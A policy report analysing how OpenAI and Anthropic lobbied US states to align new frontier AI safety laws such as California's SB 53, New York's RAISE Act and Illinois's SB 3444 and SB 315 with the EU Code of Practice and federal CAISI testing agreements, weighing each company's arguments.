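# Lobbying by frontier AI developers to align new AI laws with existing frameworks

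## The laws, codes and company policies at issue

Since mid-2025, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and their trade groups, have asked lawmakers to align new AI laws with existing frameworks. Depending on the company and the month, the framework has been a California statute, a European code of practice, a testing agreement with the US government or the companies' own safety policies. The companies argue that matching rules spare them duplicate work. Critics answer that matching locks in rules the companies already meet. Both claims depend on what the existing rules require, which differs considerably. Some carry fines, while the federal testing agreements are voluntary.

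### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *California SB 53* (2025) defines frontier models as those whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places its main duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

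A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Typically, the company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the protections it promised for that level before deciding whether to release it. These might be filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone would need to run a copy).

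Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI firms made voluntary safety commitments, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They promised to be open about how they assess risk, but kept the right to withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. By late September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. California's legislators built on these documents in SB 53. In the bill's findings, they acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily established published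 frameworks as a best practice, but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

### California: one bill vetoed, a milder one signed

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut the whole system down. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have set auditing standards and adjusted which models the law covered. Penalties would have reached up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) lists these provisions and Newsom's reasons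 for the veto. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI systems were heading.

Newsom then commissioned a working group led by academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its June 2025 report emphasized transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Lawmakers narrowed the bill further to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee called the result "light-touch". On 11 September 2025, it listed Anthropic as a supporter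 and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents, but cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions to reflect the latest amendments.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protections, cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models used only internally. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum, so the developer picks its own thresholds and protections. It can also change them, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

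The penalty clause lets the state enforce the framework that a large developer writes for itself. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

Several reporting duties sit alongside the framework:

- With each new frontier model, the developer publishes a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.
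- A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internally used models, normally every three months.
- Any frontier developer, large or not, reports critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. Where someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- Employees who work on these risks can report a danger to the authorities without retaliation, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel as well.

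### The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice

The EU first passed a binding law, the AI Act, and then added a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

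That chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory adopts a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must define risk tiers and explain which risks the company will accept and why. The signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again.

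SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. It requires developers to describe how they weigh risk before release and to follow that description. The EU code also lets signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to defend them. By the time a model goes on the market, they must normally give the AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification for proceeding and the relevant test results. They must also use independent outside evaluators or justify not using them.

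The Code's incident deadlines are mostly shorter than California's, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. SB 53 is stricter on publication. It requires developers to publish their frameworks online, while the Code requires only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

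The European Commission enforces the Act through the AI Office, and providers can use the Code to show that they comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also request a model's withdrawal or recall. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to hold technical talks with providers first and use its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

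### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026.

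Under an agreement, government evaluators examine a model before its release and may examine it again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do without them. Some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

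CAISI's testing is independent evaluation, meaning an outside test of the model itself. In a third-party audit, by contrast, an outsider checks whether the company follows its own framework and the law. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, and its account of the agreements includes no penalties and no duty to publish a framework.

The federal arrangements kept changing through 2026. In August the White House finalised separate voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. By mid-October it had also released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leading AI companies. Londono (2026) called it a path toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. CAISI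 also seems to have been renamed. A November Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), calls the Commerce Department's centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reports that the White House has drawn the centre's officials into an informal reporting line.

### Three ways to align a new law with an old one

A request for "alignment" or "harmonisation" can mean at least three things, with very different effects on a bill. Suppose a state senator introduces a bill that requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer follows it. The state's attorney general enforces both requirements.

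**Deemed compliance** is a rule under which meeting or joining one regime counts as meeting another. For example, an amendment might provide that any developer with a CAISI agreement satisfies the whole act. The state's requirements to publish a framework and undergo an audit would then apply only to developers without an agreement. For developers with one, the public would have only the government's testing to rely on. If the amendment recognised signatures to the EU Code instead, a signatory would still have a framework, but it would send the full text to an office in Brussels instead of having to publish it, and it would review its own adherence each year instead of undergoing the state's audit.

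That second version would also give a signature more weight in the American state than it has in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

The effect of a deemed-compliance clause depends heavily on its drafting. The one in SB 53 is strict. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules only if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and then breaches the federal standard also violates California law. If the hypothetical bill had a clause this strict, its audit requirement would still apply unless the other regime required an equally demanding audit.

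**Mirroring** means writing a new law to copy the text and duties of an existing one. If the senator rewrote the bill to mirror SB 53, it would still require a published framework but not an audit, because SB 53 doesn't require one. The state would still have its own law, so its attorney general could sue even if California's did not. New York mirrored SB 53 when it amended its RAISE Act in 2026. The new definition of a frontier model comes "nearly verbatim" from California's, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. But mirroring doesn't have to weaken a bill. If the senator instead copied Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly third-party audits, the bill would keep both the framework and the audit.

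**Preemption** occurs when a higher level of government displaces a lower one's laws on the same subject. If Congress preempted state laws on frontier AI safety, neither duty in the hypothetical bill would bind anyone. The federal statute might impose a framework duty, an audit requirement, both or neither. California's SB 53 already preempts city and county rules adopted from 2025 onwards that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

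### Timeline

Massachusetts has its own frontier AI bill, S. 2630. It was still at an early stage when CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared the state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the EU Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | OpenAI writes to Governor Newsom to ask that California align its rules with federal and European ones |
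| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
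| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | The Massachusetts bill is still pending |

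## OpenAI's case for recognising existing commitments and matching state laws

OpenAI asked American states for two different kinds of alignment within a year. In August 2025, it asked California to accept a company's European or federal commitments in place of the state's own rules. By May 2026, it wanted large states to pass matching laws. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, presented both requests. In the months between them, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that combined the first idea with protection from lawsuits.

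### The August 2025 letter

Lehane (2025) wrote *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, on 11 August, while SB 53 was still before California's legislators. He asked the state to consider frontier developers "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice. A "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency would also be enough. OpenAI was well placed to qualify either way, since it had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and already had an agreement with CAISI.

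Lehane's main argument was that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. A company that had prepared a safety framework for the EU would also have to satisfy a regulator in California, and any differences between the two regimes would create extra work without necessarily making anyone safer. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) described the problem as national. About 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year, and the company warned that a patchwork of them could slow innovation without improving safety.

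Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews that a state "simply cannot do". For example, evaluators need classified knowledge of nuclear weapons to test whether a model gives real help with one. He wrote that a state "genuinely interested in safety" should give developers a reason to work with the agencies best equipped for such tests.

Lehane also expected Chinese companies to ignore American state laws and to benefit if their US competitors had to meet inconsistent standards. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry burdened by regulations.

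Finally, he asked California to spare smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear. He warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. According to OpenAI's post, that law had made it much harder to build housing because its broader effects "weren't well understood" at the time.

### What the exemption would have removed from SB 53

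Lehane proposed no statutory text, so the effect of his idea would have depended on the drafting. Read literally, though, "state requirements" covers every requirement in a state's law. The table applies that reading to the main duties of a large developer under SB 53 as Newsom later signed it.

| Duty under SB 53 | If the developer had signed the EU Code | If the developer had only a CAISI agreement |
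|---|---|---|
| Publish the safety framework | It would send the full text to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary | It would have no duty to publish one |
| Follow the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission could act under the AI Act, but California could not | Nobody could impose a penalty |
| Publish a report with each new model | It would send a Model Report to the AI Office | Government evaluators might test the model, with no duty on the company to publish |
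| Report critical safety incidents to California | It would report serious incidents to European authorities | It would owe California no report |
| Send California summaries of the risks from internal use | It would owe California no summary | It would owe California no summary |

Some of these losses would have affected the public and others state officials. Anyone can read a published framework and compare it with what the company does. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. But the Office of Emergency Services reads the incident reports, and from 2027 it must send lawmakers and the governor a yearly summary with the names removed. That summary would not have covered exempt companies.

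The Attorney General would also have lost the power to enforce SB 53's ban on large developers making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. That ban gives the published frameworks much of their value, since a company could otherwise advertise careful procedures and quietly abandon them.

Most of the companies that SB 53 targets would have qualified. Of the five that Brookings names, only Meta is missing from the Commission's list of signatories to the Code. SB 53's main duties would therefore have applied only to Meta and perhaps a few other companies.

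The timing was also awkward. For the seven months between SB 53 taking effect in January 2026 and European enforcement starting in August, a company that had signed the Code would have been exempt from California's penalties and not yet subject to Europe's.

### Objections to the letter, and what OpenAI can answer

Under Lehane's wording, a company would have counted as compliant in California just by signing the Code. If it then broke the Code, it would have kept its exemption unless lawmakers had added a condition that he did not mention. California would also have struggled to notice the breach, since signatories send their unredacted frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. The state could not have enforced the Code either, because only the Commission can decide whether to pursue a provider under the AI Act. The Commission might let a breach pass for reasons unrelated to Californians.

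*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack post by nomadsvagabonds, objects that Lehane called for harmonisation but was actually asking for substitution. Harmonisation means aligning definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Substitution means letting one regime stand in for another, which leaves the second government with nothing to enforce. The post misquotes the letter, but the letter's actual wording supports this point just as well.

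nomadsvagabonds added that California would have kept fewer powers than the EU kept for itself. In Europe, the AI Act remains in force behind the Code. In California, the exemption would have switched off the law.

The case against accepting a CAISI agreement is even stronger, because such an agreement is voluntary and does not require the company to publish a framework. Lehane did not say what a "safety-oriented agreement" had to contain, so one with few requirements might have qualified a company for the same exemption as a thorough one.

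OpenAI has a good answer to objections about the Code's substance, because the Code is stricter than SB 53 on release decisions and outside evaluation and is backed by much larger fines. The AI Act applies to OpenAI's models in Europe whether or not the company signs the Code, so a signatory that ignored the Code would still be taking a serious legal risk. Where a company sells the same model in Europe and California, its precautions for Europeans also protect Californians.

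This is a reasonable argument for trusting European supervision, at least since August 2026. It is a much weaker argument for California to give up SB 53's publication requirements, which are stricter than the European ones.

OpenAI can also say that a real test is worth more than a document. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to examine a model, while CAISI's evaluators do. California did not have to choose between a published framework and a classified test for biological weapons, though the test might well have been the better choice if it had. SB 53 leaves developers free to work with CAISI and does not ask state officials to evaluate models. As nomadsvagabonds argued, a state can require published protocols, demand incident reports and protect whistleblowers without access to secrets. Lehane's point about expertise would have been a good argument against a bill that set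 up a Californian testing laboratory, but SB 53 does not do that.

Lehane's argument about incentives deserves more credit. A company can leave a voluntary agreement, and an exemption from state law would give it a reason to stay. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign agreements with CAISI until May 2026, and a reward might have persuaded them to sign sooner. But Lehane offered the exemption for either commitment. All three companies appear on the Commission's list for the Code's safety chapter, so they would have qualified that way and had no extra reason to let CAISI test anything. His argument would have been considerably better if he had asked for the exemption only for companies that made both commitments.

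SB 53 as signed avoids some of the duplication OpenAI objected to. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so OpenAI can start from the framework it wrote for the EU. It can also publish the model report California requires as part of a system card, which developers commonly release with new models. Some duplication remains, mainly because California and the EU define reportable incidents differently and require separate reports on different schedules.

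The argument about small firms lost most of its force within three weeks, when lawmakers dropped the future audits and raised the revenue threshold on 29 August. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it need not write a safety framework. The exemption suited start-ups poorly anyway, because large companies are the most likely to have a federal testing agreement or to have signed the European Code. Lehane's separate request to leave small developers out altogether would have helped start-ups more directly.

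The argument about China does not clearly favour the exemption either. The EU Code also places burdens on American companies, and OpenAI had just volunteered to sign it. Lehane could reply that he objected to inconsistency, not to regulation as such. In that case, the damage to American competitiveness cannot exceed the cost of meeting California's extra requirements, and he did not estimate that cost.

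### California's narrower version

Newsom accepted part of the principle in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), sent to the state senate on 29 September. He wrote that businesses should not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements across jurisdictions", and that California should align with national standards provided they "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill".

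SB 53 recognises outside rules only for incident reporting, and only federal ones at least as strict as California's. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer that takes this route counts as compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, so California can still penalise it for falling short. The Office of Emergency Services must also withdraw its approval of the federal standard if that standard is no longer strict enough. This wording addresses the complaint that signing a commitment does not amount to complying with it, and shows that lawmakers could reduce duplication without handing over enforcement.

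OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53, but it responded politely to the result. The company told reporters that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Fortune (2025). That description fit only one of the law's duties. The law kept the framework, the model reports and the penalties, and it did not count signing the European Code towards compliance.

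### Illinois SB 3444: the same mechanism with a liability shield

The broader idea returned in Illinois on 4 February 2026, when Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill would have been called, a developer that had written a safety protocol "in a manner substantially similar to this Act" could take a short cut. It "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)" if it did one of two things:

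- It agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article on codes of practice.
- It made an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its models, supported evaluations of them and let the government release information about models already on the market.

The bill was drafted more carefully than Lehane's letter. Besides signing an agreement, a developer would have needed its own safety protocol. The bill specified what a federal agreement had to contain and required any company relying on one to certify to the state's Attorney General that the agreement qualified. The agreement had to allow the government to publish information, but no one was required to publish any.

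But the reward was much larger, because subsection (a) protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal if a person did it. To qualify in the ordinary way, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a transparency report. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

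Suppose a group uses a model to help make a nerve agent and kills 200 people in Chicago, and the victims' families discover that the developer skipped a test that any careful company would have run. Under the usual law of negligence, the families could ask a court to decide whether the developer had failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure contributed to the deaths. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that the developer intended the harm or was reckless, which generally means that it knew of a serious risk and went ahead regardless. This protection would not have applied if the attack had injured 50 people and caused little property damage, so the developer would have been better protected after the worse disaster.

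Two legal scholars were critical. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for highly dangerous activities, for which liability typically does not depend on fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said that companies would get near-total protection in exchange for "a very weak requirement".

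The Illinois bill made publication only a condition of its shield from lawsuits, so a company that published nothing would have lost that protection but would not have been fined. The bill also accepted compliance with a "substantially similar" framework from another state. By then, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish frameworks. If Illinois had recognised that law as similar, those companies could have gained protection from lawsuits there for work they already had to do.

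*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported OpenAI's support on 10 April, citing Wired. The bill was still in committee at the time, according to PPC Land. A spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while "still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people and businesses". The reasoning appears to be that a developer might hold back a useful product if it could owe billions of dollars because a stranger misused its model, and that legal protection might persuade a reluctant company to publish a protocol. The second argument was weak in 2026, because California already required publication.

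Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of US state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which lawmakers later turned into SB 315.

In May, OpenAI backed away from part of an Illinois bill it had supported. Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote for the company, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes this written testimony to the Illinois Senate, which X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) dates to 12 May. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it offered "a pathway toward harmonization with emerging national standards". She said the company had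 been silent about the safe harbor and some people had taken its silence for endorsement.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with SB 3444, which was built around the shield. The protocol and the transparency report were conditions for getting the shield, and the European and federal short cut was another way to meet those conditions. Without the shield, the bill would have had almost nothing left to harmonise. Transformer also reported that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". None of this proves that OpenAI wrote the shield, but it makes it unlikely that the company took no position on it.

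Niedermeyer's disavowal was also limited to liability. In the passages Transformer quoted, she still spoke well of the bill's route to harmonisation. OpenAI's position on recognising outside commitments changed because of a new plan for the states, which did not depend on exemptions.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism" because it reverses the usual order, in which Congress sets a national rule and the states follow it. Under the plan, several large states pass matching laws first. Companies then follow the common rules everywhere, and Congress can later adopt them as the national standard.

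By February 2026, Lehane was describing the California and New York laws as "landmark AI safety legislation" in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026). In a May interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he said the aim was for big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He named privacy law as his model. He said OpenAI had already had success in California and New York, and that Illinois was next.

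He would have liked to "wave a magic wand" and get a federal law, but California, New York and Illinois were not waiting for Congress. He reasoned that they were going to regulate anyway, so only the content of their rules was still open. If the first few states wrote the same rules, a company could run one compliance programme for all of them, and later states could copy the text.

Lehane called governors "incredibly important" because they have the final word on a bill. He thought that Newsom and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, were especially sensitive to the risk that their states would lose some of the AI economy if they adopted a strict law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any single company had engineered the governor's decisions.

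Critics say OpenAI is presenting its second choice as a principle. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, describes reverse federalism as a backup that OpenAI adopted once the Trump administration was struggling, in late 2025, to get Congress to override state laws. Lehane more or less conceded this order of preference in his remark about the magic wand. It is also unclear whether the company had a plan before 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that fought OpenAI over SB 53, told Politico that everything the company did before Illinois "looked extremely reactive and haphazard". He regarded Illinois as a deliberate reset. He said he had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, but it endorsed SB 315, which requires them.

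Calvin's reading fits the record better than the view that OpenAI was working towards a common state standard from the start. In August 2025, the company wanted California to exempt it from the duties it later presented as a template. As late as April 2026, it was supporting a bill that offered a different template.

OpenAI has also put more resources behind the new approach. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reported that the company hired three people for state policy, including a Republican policy veteran for the Southeast. The Republican hire matters because the strategy had so far worked only in states run by Democrats, and a national standard would need Republican states too. Lehane had suggested to Politico that laws in Republican states might emphasise children's safety more.

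OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that is pushing for federal law to override state laws. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's own lobbying. OpenAI had made statements distancing itself from the group in May. The two efforts do not strictly contradict each other, since Congress could copy the states' rules and then forbid states to add more. Lehane's version does start from what the states have passed. Semafor reported in June that OpenAI was urging Congress to build on existing state measures, which it called a notable departure from earlier Republican attempts at preemption.

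### The common core and its limits

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Nine days later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, set out what he thought every state's law should contain:

- A developer documents a safety framework, assesses the risks of its frontier models and publishes the assessments and their results.
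- It reports serious safety incidents.
- Independent auditors hold it to account.

He credited California with the disclosure rules and New York with showing that another state could adopt them. He wrote that Illinois had "complemented" these rules by requiring independent verification. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives some support to his claim that the plan is working. In the firm's view, the three states have "effectively created a national compliance standard".

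Asking for matching state laws is a large change from OpenAI's August 2025 letter. Under the letter's proposal, a company could have satisfied California by making a commitment to another authority. Under matching laws, each state keeps its own statute and Attorney General, so a developer that breaks its framework may have to answer in several states at once. Signing the European Code does not exempt it from any of these laws.

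In 2025 Lehane cited the federal government's expertise to argue that California should accept a CAISI agreement in place of its own rules. In July 2026 he cited it to argue for dividing the work, with states requiring disclosure and audits while federal experts test the models. That division answers the most serious criticism of the letter, since CAISI's tests would add to the published frameworks instead of replacing them.

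Lehane warned against "policy creep", his term for legislators adding provisions beyond the core, often to win votes for a bill. He accepted that they sometimes have to, but argued that too many additions would bring back the patchwork. He said the laws would be hard for regulators to enforce and confusing for consumers, and that developers, especially small ones, would spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety.

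He used "mission creep" to mean states taking on work that he thinks belongs to Washington, including managing major national security risks and conducting "highly technical reviews" for which federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems. The point about expertise is more persuasive here than in the letter, because he was objecting to states testing models themselves, which SB 53 never asked California to do.

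The warning about policy creep is harder to apply. When Lehane wrote, two of the three laws lacked part of his core. SB 53 does not require audits, and according to Transformer, New York's legislators had removed them from the RAISE Act after industry opposition. A year earlier, a state that added yearly audits would have departed from California's text, and OpenAI's argument about inconsistency would have applied to it. Once OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill, audits became part of the standard. By August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and in September it called for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

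The common core can therefore grow, which is a point in OpenAI's favour, but Lehane gave no test for distinguishing useful additions from policy creep. Whistleblower protection, for example, is in SB 53 and among the requirements Lehane wanted in federal law, but it is not one of his three elements for the states. A legislator in a fourth state who copied SB 53's whistleblower protection would be mirroring California but going beyond OpenAI's core.

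## Anthropic's case for endorsing SB 53 and adding duties state by state

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, four weeks after Lehane asked California to exempt companies with European or federal commitments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill. In 2026 Anthropic supported state bills that imposed considerably more duties, including some it had criticised or left out of its own proposals a year earlier. The Trump administration's AI adviser accused it of trying to burden competitors, and AI safety advocates later accused it of asking for too little.

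### The endorsement

In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Developers were publishing frameworks and test results voluntarily, and Anthropic's main argument for a legal duty was that competition might increasingly push them to cut back on safety work and disclosure as their models became more powerful. A law requiring every large developer to disclose would prevent any of them from getting ahead by disclosing less.

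Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would change little for it, saying SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards as examples, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED about the risk testing that companies would have to disclose: "This is something that Anthropic actually already does." He said Anthropic had managed it while growing quickly, so other large companies could too.

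A legal duty that requires only what a company already does can still be useful if it stops the company from backing out later. SB 53 requires developers to keep disclosing their safety frameworks, but it lets them weaken those frameworks if they publish and justify the change.

Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic did not support SB 1047 in July 2024 but proposed changes that might have won its support, Axios reported. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about the bill because the precise tests it required could quickly go out of date. That is a reasonable objection to writing particular tests into law, but it is much weaker against SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and outside audits, which did not depend on a particular test.

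Anthropic also asked for improvements to SB 53:

- The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was an acceptable start, but it might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and protections.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

The last request would have brought back something like SB 1047's state board. Anthropic did not ask lawmakers to restore the outside audits they had cut from SB 53 ten days earlier.

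Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which cited California lobbying records. It is hard to tell what the money was for. Besides removing the audits and reducing the fines, late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections and relaxed incident reporting. The news outlet asked for records of lawmakers' contact with industry, but Wiener did not respond and legislative officials refused to release them. Amodei (2025) did write, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, that the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

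### Anthropic's July 2025 proposal compared with SB 53

Anthropic had published its own outline of a transparency law on 7 July 2025, two months before it endorsed SB 53. According to Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a state, a national government or an international body could use the outline. The company wanted light and flexible rules because methods of testing models go out of date within months.

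| | Anthropic's July 2025 outline | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Only the largest, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending | Main duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from misaligned models acting autonomously | Catastrophic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks |
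| Safety framework | The developer publishes it and certifies that it is complying | The developer publishes it, covers ten subjects and justifies any material change |
| Report on each new model | A system card with test procedures, results and protections | A transparency report with risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Reports to the government | None | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
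| Whistleblowers | Existing protections would apply to employees who report lies about compliance | The law adds its own protections and requires an anonymous channel at large developers |
| Violations | Lying about compliance with the framework | Breaking the framework, failing to publish or report, or making materially false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic's outline and SB 53 differ most on enforcement. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, skips the test for one model and admits it. SB 53 lets California penalise the developer for skipping the test. Anthropic's outline would not have, because the only violation it included was lying about compliance.

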